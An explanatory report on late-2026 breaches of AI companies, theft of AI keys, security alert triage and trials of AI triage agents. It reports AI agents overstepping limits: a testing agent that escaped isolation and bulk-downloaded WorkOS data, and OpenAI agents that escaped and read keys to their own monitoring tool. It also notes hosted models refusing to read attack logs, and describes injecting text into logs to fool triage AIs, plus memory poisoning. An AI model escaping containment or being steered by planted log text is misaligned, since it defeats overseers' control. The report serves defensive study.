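Fireworks had two breaches in three weeks. It discovered the first on 6 October and later attributed it to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The thieves took billing information and credentials such as passwords and keys. A limited number of accounts also had datasets and incomplete models stolen, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

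The second breach came through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Fireworks noticed it quickly, according to the Russian business site Инк, but its customers heard about it much later. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run models and to classify customers' conversations with Notion's AI.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
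|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Criminals attack the cloud supplier | |
| 24 October | They reach Fireworks' machines, and Fireworks notices | 1 |
| 2 November | Notion learns of the incident | 9 |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks | 1 |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the attackers may have reached customer data | 3 |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes a notice about the second breach | 3 |
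| 12 November | Notion states that the incident affected under 1% of workspaces and that it has contacted those customers | 3 |

Notion's statement therefore came 19 days after Fireworks' detection, and nearly half of that time passed before Fireworks first notified Notion. Fireworks must have needed some time to work out whose data the attackers had reached, but Notion disconnected a day after the first notice, three days before Fireworks told it that customer data might be involved. A short warning on 25 October would probably have been enough for Notion to disconnect eight days earlier.

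UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that the attackers had copies of chats that included everything the users typed. An earlier warning would have given anyone who had pasted a password into a chat more time to change it, though it wouldn't have recovered the stolen data.

Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that thieves took personal data, including driving licence numbers. Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* reports that Uber dates the hack of its supplier to 9 October, which fits poorly with this timeline because it is three days after Fireworks says it discovered the first breach. The attackers may still have been using stolen credentials that day, or the two companies may be dating different events.

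Cursor, which makes coding tools, suffered the worst consequences. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage area the two companies shared. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, a thief used that key to copy old records of coding sessions, found credentials in some of them, and used those credentials to enter Cursor's internal tools.

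Cursor's monitoring detected the unusual activity. The company cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials, but the attackers already held another credential that could publish software in Cursor's marketplace, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. On 29 October they used it to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a tampered copy that tried to give them remote access to users' computers. The copy stayed up for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. Cursor announced the incident the next day and said a key step would have failed on most machines, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

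The alarm at Cursor worked, but containment still failed. After an alert about a stolen key, the engineers have to cancel the key, list everything the thief could have read with it, and cancel any credentials in those files. If the furniture retailer's support agent leaked 300 customer conversations, the engineer would need to cancel the agent's credential and search those conversations for passwords.

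### An employee, an outside company and a silence

Monitoring at WorkOS, whose products help developers build business software, did not detect an AI agent that first got into an internal sales application on 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, but by then the agent had finished a bulk download of customers' contact details and summaries of their conversations with the company, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026).

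The agent belonged to a security researcher who was testing ARTEX, a program that uses AI agents to look for weaknesses in computer systems. The researcher came forward and told WorkOS that the agent had escaped from an isolated test, much as OpenAI's agents had in July. menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* notes that an independent firm matched the researcher's records with the company's logs, but that nobody has published how the agent escaped. The researcher also says they deleted the data, but outsiders can't confirm this.

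WorkOS admitted to four failings, which Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) also lists. The application was open to the internet, it accepted a predictable credential meant for developers, it didn't limit bulk requests, and the monitoring didn't flag any of this. According to menow.fr, the mass download happened on the same day as the discovery, so an alert on unusual volume might have come only hours before the employee discovered the break-in. An alert on the developers' credential could have come five days earlier, and false alarms would have been rare because that credential should not have worked on a live system.

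The hosting company Northflank learned of its breach from an outside company, Wiz, which sent it an alert at 11:43 UTC on 30 October. An engineer reviewed the alert a minute later, and the first fix was in place at 12:02, according to Northflank's status page as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Northflank told customers that day to assume that the attackers could read all their stored secrets and to replace them all. Nineteen minutes is an excellent response time, but nobody has published how long the attackers had been in its systems, and customers were already reporting that strangers were using their AI keys.

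Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, disclosed the least. In *Security Disclosure*, the company's chief technology officer, Allam (2026), told customers on Sunday 1 November that an attacker had read some organisations' stored settings. Allam added that the company had blocked the method and emailed everyone affected with steps to limit the damage. The notice omits when the company detected the attack and how many customers it affected, but on the first day the emailed advice matters more than a complete history.

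### Why thieves want access to AI models

Platforms like these store their customers' settings in environment variables, which programs read when they run. The settings often include keys for AI models. Such a key, also called an access token, lets a program send requests to a model at the key owner's expense. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), Wiz counted at least 14 developer platforms with incidents between October and early November, but it found no common flaw and had too little evidence to blame one group.

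Attackers steal access to AI models mainly to resell it. Google's researchers describe services that collect and sell this stolen access. One of them, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that a thief who supplied the service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Security people call this kind of theft LLMJacking. It runs up charges much faster than the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on a victim's machines.

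Some buyers may want the answers as training data. The coding tool OpenCode blamed a distillation attack for its breach on 16 October. Railway, another hosting company, suspects, but hasn't confirmed, that its attackers' customers were also distilling models. Nobody knows what Perplexity's attacker planned to do with the two models.

A copied key keeps working until its owner cancels it with the AI provider, so removing the intruder doesn't end the theft. Railway removed its intruder on 21 October, a day after the break-in began, yet strangers ran up an estimated $740,000 on its customers' keys, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Fireworks warned its customers that deleting a key from the hosting platform doesn't stop a thief from using it. The day after the attack, OpenCode told its users to replace their keys, but some had already lost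 more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

Often, though, there is time to act. Wiz followed two companies whose keys leaked through one of the platforms. In both cases the thieves made a single test call within 30 minutes, then waited days before using the keys heavily. The first key received between 14 and 120 calls a day until the fourth day, when someone made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The second key, which was restricted, received 1.7 million calls in 13 hours starting on the seventh day.

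An alert on total spending would have missed the test calls, which thieves choose for that reason. An alert on the first use of a key from an unfamiliar address would have caught them, but it would also go off whenever a developer moved the program to a new server. A decoy key looks better, and the furniture retailer could leave an unused AI key among its settings and set an alert for any model call that used it. Because the thieves test keys within half an hour and sell them days later, the retailer would have most of a week's warning, provided they test every key they find. A decoy would have given Sysdig's victim only a few minutes.

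METR, the research organisation that later investigated OpenAI's agents, had no such warning. Someone stole one of its API keys in March and used it for three weeks, spending credits worth about $600,000. METR's researchers routinely send huge numbers of requests to models, so the thief's use looked like normal research, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* explains. The model's developer had supplied the credits free, so there was also no bill to alert METR. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* adds that METR's dashboard didn't show everyone the requests the provider had refused for exceeding its limits, which might have been a clue. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

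Overnight spending alerts need to wake somebody. Mint describes a startup founder whose stolen access began running up charges at 11 on a Friday night. By morning the founder had about 50 email alerts, each reporting a charge of a few dollars, and a total bill of $449. A fixed spending cap would have stopped the loss without waking anyone, but a cap also cuts off legitimate customers when demand is unexpectedly high.

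### Cathedral's agents at Anthropic

In October, Cathedral, whose founders include former members of the US government's defunct Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic. Its staff had tried for a few days and failed. The agents then took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They reached meeting transcripts, salary records and internal messages. Cathedral presented this as a warning that flaws in ordinary office software can expose even the most advanced companies.

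Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as narrower. It said Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, exposing contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners but no model weights or source code. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws, and it accused Cathedral of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

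The two accounts mostly agree on the facts but differ on how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Neither gives the time of Anthropic's first alert, which is needed to judge how well the alarms worked. "Some of the activity" could mean the first suspicious login or the last of many copied files, and "the same day" could mean the day of the alert or the day of the report. If the alert came after the agents had read the salary records, it was accurate but too late to prevent that.

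### A recording device in a conference room

Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 and accused the engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

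Whatever the court decides, a device of that kind would get past nearly every detector described so far. It could record a conversation without a login, file transfer or tool call, and a short conversation may be enough to steal know-how. A company has to rely on searches of its rooms, rules about what staff may bring into them, and reports from colleagues who notice something odd.

### How fast an AI attacker can work

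In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that the two OpenAI models could take over its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network used for practice. The institute had hardened the network and planted no deliberate way in, yet both models compromised it without human help in every completed run. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

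The test conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. No defenders were active either, so the test can't show whether the models would have set off alarms or whether anyone could have stopped them. Running ordinary detectors over the network's logs could show how early the first alert would have come.

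It does show that a skilled intrusion is now cheap and doesn't require a skilled person, and records from live systems support this. Help Net Security reports a case in which an agent went from searching public code for secrets to stealing data in five minutes. In another, attackers went from one compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. Schwartau's example team, which takes nine minutes to respond, would be too late to stop the first attack but might just stop the second.

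### Why the published cases mislead

The table includes only attacks that someone noticed, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose attackers broke into 100 companies in October, and 40 noticed within a week, another 20 noticed by the end of November, and the other 40 still don't know. If every company that knew about its intrusion published it, the record in early December would hold 60 cases, two thirds of them detected within a week, while the true share would be 40%. More October cases may well appear, since Steven Adair, who runs the security company Volexity, told Mint to expect a "massive number" of disclosures in the coming weeks and months.

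Companies also choose much of what they publish. Perplexity, for example, had a success to report. Platforms that store other people's keys have little choice but to disclose a theft, because their customers must replace the keys. Privacy laws also require some notices, such as Uber's to its drivers. A company that loses only its own research has neither of these reasons to disclose the theft, so the public record probably overrepresents thefts of keys and customer data relative to thefts of weights or ideas.

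Authorised attackers can fill part of the gap, because they know what they did. In July, researchers from the security company Hacktron, working with Anthropic's Claude, found a flaw in common image-processing software and used it to reach an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that this let them read private code. They tried the same flaw on other large companies, sending thousands of images and repeatedly crashing the programs that processed them. According to TechRadar's *White hat hackers just breached OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude*, they know of only one company, Shopify, that noticed. Others may have noticed and kept quiet, but it is easy to set an alarm for repeated crashes in a program that handles strangers' files.

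## Studies of people and AI systems that handle alerts

An engineer at Northflank opened the alert from Wiz within a minute. Most alerts wait longer, and some are never read. In larger organisations, alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), a team of analysts who check them and either close them or pass them to more experienced colleagues. Researchers have interviewed these analysts, counted their alerts and tested AI systems that take over part of the work.

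### Alarms that are correct and still useless

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 staff of security operations centers (SOCs) and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them British. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. In the survey, one person said that 1 in 100 alerts was a real threat and another said 50 in 200.

The interviewees blamed only part of this on bad detectors. They called an alarm false if nothing relevant to security had happened, and a "benign trigger" if the detector had correctly matched its pattern but the activity was legitimate. One experienced responder thought most alarms were benign triggers. One SOC had a customer that sold drop tables, a kind of folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm, and the SOC couldn't safely switch the rule off.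 A better detector would fix false alarms, but recognizing a benign trigger like this one takes someone who knows what the company sells.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted the alerts at a US supercomputing centre's security operations centre, which had nine staff. The centre's network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and 0.01% came from successful ones. The daily total ranged from 24,000 to 134,000. Even at 24,000, each person would have had about 2,700 alerts a day, or 44 hours of work at a minute each, so a team like this has to group or discard alerts by rule.

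Reading more of the network alerts wouldn't have caught every attack either, because four of the 11 successful attacks in that period could not be detected from them. The centre runs an unusually open network, so the proportions at a company may differ.

People who receive too many worthless alerts stop checking each one properly, which is known as alert fatigue. The evidence for it is mostly self-reported by staff. In a survey by Vectra, which sells detection tools, respondents said that 62% of alerts are ignored, and 71% of respondents worried every week about missing an attack, according to Dark Reading's *SOC Teams*.

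The harm from ignoring alerts depends on how staff choose which ones to ignore. One attack at the supercomputing centre set off 1,101 alerts, so an analyst who skipped 62% of them at random would still have seen about 400. An analyst who ignores a whole category of alerts, or every alert from a tool with a bad reputation, can miss an attack completely. In 2013, criminals broke into the US retailer Target to steal customers' card data. Target's new $1.6 million malware detector raised an alarm, and the SOC in Bangalore passed it to staff in Minneapolis, who did not act on it.

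Experienced analysts seem to judge alarms well without being able to explain how. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of one SOC judged real alarms from their own systems. They judged 83% correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is small, but if the result holds more widely, analysts' notes are a poor guide for the night shift and poor training data for an AI system.

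### Staff as a detector

People outside the SOC also raise alarms. An employee at WorkOS noticed heavy load and exposed the intrusion that the company's monitoring had missed.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) provides the best evidence on staff reports. Phishing emails trick readers into giving away a password or opening a hostile file. Over 15 months, a company with more than 56,000 staff sent simulated phishing emails to 14,773 employees during their normal work and gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting anything suspicious. The company designed the emails, and a security research centre in Zurich paid for part of the study.

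About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email's delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that a campaign aimed at 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, one probably within five minutes. The estimate is an extrapolation because the company didn't send its test emails in bulk.

The study put the accuracy of reports at 68%, which presumably includes reports of the simulated emails. Of the 7,191 other reports, 3,531 concerned harmless emails and 2,371 concerned spam, so only about 18% concerned anything worse. That share is still far higher than the one in 10,000 for network alerts. A filter sorted the reports first, so the IT department had to judge only about one and a half reports a day. In the last five months of the study, the reports pointed to 252 real campaigns.

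Employees kept reporting suspicious emails over time, and those who heard from the company that they had been right reported more. Employees who fell for a test email and then saw a voluntary training page became more likely to fall for later ones, perhaps because the page made them feel that the company was protecting them.

A small firm has fewer employees who can report a phishing email. Employees who frequently used computers reported 22% of the simulated emails. If all 12 of the furniture retailer's support staff received the same phishing email and each had a 22% chance of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance of at least one report, but only about a 23% chance of one within five minutes. An email sent to only one of them would go unreported 78% of the time.

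Heartfield and Loukas (2018), in *Detecting Semantic Social Engineering Attacks with the Weakest Link*, found that even a small group of people can catch most attacks that rely on deception. They gave 26 people a reporting program to use on their own computers for 45 days. Technical defences alone missed 81% of the attacks, while more than 90% were reported by at least one participant. The participants knew the study was about spotting attacks, so they were probably more watchful than office workers.

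People notice when a message doesn't fit what they know, such as an invoice from a supplier the company dropped last year. They can also report their own mistakes. In Lain and colleagues' study, 6% of those who fell for a test email reported it at once. In a real attack, engineers would know from such a report which password to cancel. But staff can only report what they see, and nobody at the retailer would have seen the 300 look-ups, which passed between an AI agent and a database.

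### Trials of AI triage

Language models can now read an alert, search the logs and write a verdict. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's agent for sorting emails that employees report. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) covers a trial of Dropzone AI's investigation tool.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent 14 months in a university's SOC, where they built an assistant and watched analysts use it. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined what analysts in the SOC of the security company eSentire asked a language model over ten months. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested AI agents on a recorded attack, with no analysts involved.

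| Study | Sample | Setting | Main result | Who had an interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 167 analysts, 25 emails each | Online test with real emails | 3.1 to 6.5 times as many phishing emails found per minute | A Microsoft employee tested Microsoft's product |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 participants | Simulated alerts | 45–61% faster, 22–29% more accurate | The tool's maker supported the project |
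| Banstola and colleagues | 6 analysts, 108 tickets | Live SOC | An estimated 30–50% less time for the heaviest users | The researchers built the tool |
| Singh and colleagues | 45 analysts, 3,090 queries | Live SOC | Analysts used the model to make sense of alerts | One researcher worked at eSentire |
| Tsegai and colleagues | 1,247 alerts, no analysts | Replayed attack | Five common designs missed 40–70% of attack alerts | The researchers also tested a design of their own |

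All four studies of people suggest that AI systems help, but the large gains carry a risk. Bono attributes about 80% or more of the extra output to a rule that analysts never look at emails the agent has cleared. The rule saves time because most reported emails are harmless, but analysts will not see any phishing email that the agent wrongly clears. On Bono's 93 real emails, the agent made no mistakes, and analysts who used it found 88% of the phishing, against 79% for those without it. When Bono assumed an agent that misses one phishing email in five, the difference in phishing found was no longer statistically significant.

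The Dropzone trial covered only simulated alerts that somebody had already escalated, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). The trial therefore can't show how the tool would handle the harmless alerts that make up the majority. IT Brief UK reports that Dropzone did not influence the content.

Analysts in live SOCs wanted evidence more than verdicts. At eSentire, they asked for a direct answer in only 4% of their requests, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. At the university, analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in its first four weeks. They distrusted its text summaries of other tools' results, although the summaries were correct. The researchers then used ordinary code to attach screenshots of the original pages, which the language model could not have made up, and analysts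 used the assistant on 105 tickets over about the next two months.

Analysts there reused the assistant's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. The assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule about a tunnelling service that students often run on their own devices. The analysts knew students did this, but the assistant couldn't look it up with any of its tools.

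Tsegai and colleagues tested five designs of AI agent that received one alert and had to search the logs for more evidence. When the searches found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the real attack alerts. A search may find nothing because the agent looked in the wrong place, or because the attacker left no record there. Asking an agent to review its own verdict made matters worse. One design corrected 16 wrong verdicts this way but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

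Their own design separates the jobs:

1. One agent decides what evidence it needs, another collects it, and the first then commits to a proposed verdict.
2. A third agent, which doesn't share the first one's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps.
3. A judge weighs both sides and demands stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it to a person. If something is missing, the judge orders another round.

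This design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other five. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from noisy scans of a website and only two from an intruder gaining extra privileges, so the test provides little evidence about quiet attacks.

### When the AI is wrong

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people who rely too much on automation make errors of commission, by following bad advice, and errors of omission, by missing problems the machine didn't flag. Bono's trial tested for both by planting mistakes in the agent's verdicts.

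When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, analysts who saw its verdict called the email malicious 54% of the time, against 48% for those working without the agent, a difference that was not significant. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack (about 26 of 56), compared with 17% of those working alone (about 9 of 52). This is the clearest evidence that security professionals defer to a wrong AI verdict in their work.

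The analysts had reason to defer, because Bono had correctly told them that 95% of the agent's clearances in their queue were right. But a reviewer who mostly agrees with the agent adds less protection. If the agent wrongly cleared 200 phishing emails in a year, then at the rates in the trial, reviewers who couldn't see its verdict would catch 166 of them and reviewers who could see it would catch 108.

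Bono concludes that people should stop reviewing cleared emails because the review takes time and catches little. That is reasonable for ordinary phishing, but people would then catch none of the agent's misses, and nobody would measure them. A better compromise is to mix a random tenth of the cleared emails into the queue without showing the agent's verdict. On the same figures, this would catch only about 17 of the 200, but it would show how often the agent is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation.

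The university study's results fit this pattern but can't confirm it, because nobody independently checked the outcomes. The assistant called 38 alerts harmless. The analysts agreed every time, and all 38 verdicts may have been right. In all seven outright conflicts, the assistant suspected an attack and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. The analysts overruled the assistant mostly for being too suspicious. They rated only two alerts as more serious than it had, and it had called both uncertain.

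Studies outside security disagree on whether people defer to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found deference and four that didn't, with weaker effects among experts doing their own kind of work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower for cadets at the US military academy than for the general public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra work. Expertise does not always prevent deference, since Bono's subjects deferred even though they were experts doing a familiar task for performance pay.

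Practitioners expect the problem to grow. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The interviewees rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks from language models. One manager described how staff skip a review because the tool has been working, then keep skipping reviews until the model is making the decisions. Most interviewees wanted AI to err towards false alarms, which would reduce missed attacks but add to the queue of alerts that AI was meant to reduce.

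### Which responses a program can carry out alone

Target's detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this was not unusual, because most SOCs want to avoid automatic decisions that could interrupt business. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same caution about language models in 892 Reddit posts from security forums. Practitioners mostly described using the models as aids and rarely let them control a response from start to finish.

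Narrow automatic responses are already routine. Since 2020, the supercomputing centre's router has blocked the internet addresses behind some alerts without human approval. A mistaken block there inconveniences one outsider. The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried about larger mistakes, such as isolating a critical server or blocking a business partner.

Whether a program should act alone depends on how much disruption a mistake would cause, how easily someone could undo it, and how much damage an attacker could do before a person responded.

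| Response | Result of a mistake | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one record look-up | One customer waits | Program |
| Block an unfamiliar address for an hour | Some traffic fails until the block expires | Program |
| Cancel the support agent's credential | Support stops until an engineer issues a new one | Program, while paging an engineer |
| Isolate one of several serving machines | Slower answers | Program, while paging an engineer |
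| Shut down the order database | All sales stop | Person, unless the evidence is very strong |
| Wipe a machine or delete files | Lost data and lost evidence | Person |

The retailer should weigh a wrong shutdown against only the damage done while waiting for a person, who would stop the rest anyway. The hijacked agent read 75 records a minute, so it could read 675 in the roughly nine minutes an engineer needs. If each stolen record costs the retailer $20, waiting costs $13,500. If cancelling the credential by mistake costs $2,700, a fifth of that, the program should act once the odds of a real attack reach 1 to 5, as in the earlier cost calculation. A wrong shutdown of the order database might cost ten times as much, so the odds would have to reach 2 to 1.

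These thresholds change with the time of day. If an engineer is at a desk and can act in two minutes, waiting costs only $3,000, so the program should wait until the odds are nearly even. At night it should act on weaker evidence. Faber and Paté-Cornell's gate model, in which uncertain cases go to a person, would need the same adjustment.

An attacker can also exploit automatic shutdowns. Anyone who learns that a burst of look-ups cuts off the support agent can cause one every hour and keep support offline. The retailer could limit the program to two or three automatic shutdowns a day, after which an engineer has to decide whether to cut off the agent.

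### Attacks on the AI that reads the logs

Attackers write some of the text in logs, including the user names they try, the names of the files they upload and the contents of their emails, and a language model doing triage reads all of it. An attacker could plant a sentence claiming that the activity is an authorised test. Thurner and colleagues did not ask about such attacks, but their interviewees kept raising them. One, who tests systems by attacking them, said language models are "where hackers go" because most data now passes through them. Another had found a misconfigured AI assistant that revealed every employee's salary.

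Limiting what the model can do helps more than running it in-house, which doesn't stop hostile text from reaching it. Banstola and colleagues' assistant can call only a fixed set of functions that look things up and can't change anything, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but doesn't damage the SOC's systems. The triage agent's own credentials matter for the same reason, since the secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July included keys to the tool that was monitoring them.

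Read-only access doesn't prevent a false "harmless" verdict, which may be all the attacker wants. The deference in Bono's trial makes this worse, because a person who sees that verdict is less likely to find the attack. Tsegai and colleagues' separate challenger should help if the hostile text fools only one agent. But all their agents read the same evidence, and the test used recorded attacks, so the attacker couldn't write text aimed at the agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) adds the risk of memory poisoning, in which an agent that remembers earlier cases could store a false rule from one attack and apply it to the next.

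In the safest arrangement, the AI can raise the priority of any alert but can't close alerts that have few innocent explanations, such as those for a touched decoy or a refused look-up. Ordinary code that never reads the attacker's text should page an engineer about those. The AI should close any other alert as a test only if a record that the attacker can't write, such as the engineers' calendar of planned tests, supports doing so. An attacker who fools the AI can then waste people's time but can't stop engineers from being paged about the strongest signs of an attack.

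### Three in the morning

At 03:42 one night in November 2021, an attacker broke into a database server at the supercomputing centre, and by 03:44 had downloaded three files to it. Of the 1,101 alerts in Yang and colleagues' reconstruction, 1,100 concerned that server, and most of those were about attempts to break into other machines from it. An analyst who responded to the first of the 1,100 could have stopped the attack from spreading but could not have prevented the break-in.

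None of the trials resembles that night. Attacks made up 20% of the emails in Bono's queues and 18% of Tsegai and colleagues' alerts, compared with 0.01% at the supercomputing centre. People who have seen no attack for a month may be less watchful than people who expect one in every fifth email. The difference also affects AI systems. Tsegai and colleagues' design passed about 1.2% of harmless alerts to people, or 12 in their test. At 24,000 alerts a day, the same rate would send people about 280 harmless alerts.

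Unlike a paged engineer, participants in a trial also don't have to wake up, log in to see the evidence or work out whether they may shut down a system that earns money. The AI assistant may not be available either, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to read its attack logs. Hugging Face's own alert was never raised to a level that would page anyone, and a trial of analysts' accuracy would not detect that failure.

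Vendors' reconstructions have a further weakness because the staff who prepare the data already know how the attack unfolded. For example, Elastic, which sells security software, replayed the Hugging Face intrusion with mock data and showed its AI tool linking the alerts into one chain.

Lain and colleagues sent harmless attacks to real employees during ordinary work, which suggests a better test of the retailer's alarms. The retailer could have a trusted outsider touch a decoy on a random night each month, then time how long it takes someone to cut off access. Even if the engineers answered all 12 drills in a year, the true rate of unanswered pages could still be as high as 22%, because at that rate they would answer all 12 about one time in 20.

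## Plans for warning other organisations and their AI systems

A company that finds an intruder may have evidence that the next victim needs. Northflank began fixing its breach 19 minutes after Wiz alerted it, but it took nine days for Notion to hear of the attack on Fireworks. Governments and industry groups have proposed many ways to make such warnings routine. A law or draft standard indicates what its makers want, but it is poor evidence that a warning will arrive in time.

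### Flaws, attacks and incident reports

"Information sharing" can mean three different activities:

- Sharing a software flaw tells the maker of a program about a weakness, ideally before anyone exploits it. The result should be a patch.
- Sharing signs of an attack under way tells others what to look for now, such as an address the attacker uses or a key the attacker has stolen. This information may be worthless within hours.
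- Reporting an incident tells an authority, an industry body or the public what happened. It helps others to prepare, usually for a later attack.

OpenAI shared information about the July intrusion in three ways. It told the maker of its package server about a flaw, matched its findings with Hugging Face's on 20 July, and published a report in August. Only the exchange on 20 July could have helped anyone stop the agents that day.

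### Where each scheme stands

| Scheme | What it is meant to carry | State | Known warnings of an attack under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws and patches | Running since July 2026 | None, and this isn't its job |
| US government's AI information-sharing centre | Signs of attacks and other threats | Planned | None |
| CISA's AI playbook | Incidents and flaws | Published in January 2025 | None public |
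| SAFE | Incidents, near misses and notices to those affected | Draft of August 2026 | None |
| AI threat fusion centre | Intelligence about misuse of AI models | Proposal of July 2026 | None |
| Public-source monitoring for loss of control | Traces of AI systems acting outside human control | Research proposal of June 2026 | None |

Gold Eagle is the only one of these with a working system for taking in reports. President Trump created it through an executive order signed on 2 June and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, checks them and helps to distribute patches. The White House announced the clearinghouse in mid-July. A senior official said it was already taking in and validating flaws, according to The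 Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House declined to name the companies taking part, according to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

Gold Eagle has handled real information, but about flaws rather than intruders. The legal site Mondaq points out that a company under attack should still use the existing channels for incidents. Speed may be a problem even for flaws. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites a March estimate that patches came out, on average, seven days after attackers began exploiting a flaw. In the same article, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, warned that reports could wait weeks or months because the Carnegie Mellon University group that receives them had too few analysts.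 She also urged the government to record a baseline at once, since otherwise nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where competitors exchange warnings, and the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told reporters that there was no timeline and that a draft memo was still circulating within the government, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The centre appears not to have opened since. In August the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) stated that no widely adopted framework existed for sharing AI failures in confidence, which suggests that the centre was not running then. KTLA's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) is a press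 release for a body with almost the same name, which seems to be separate from the government's plan.

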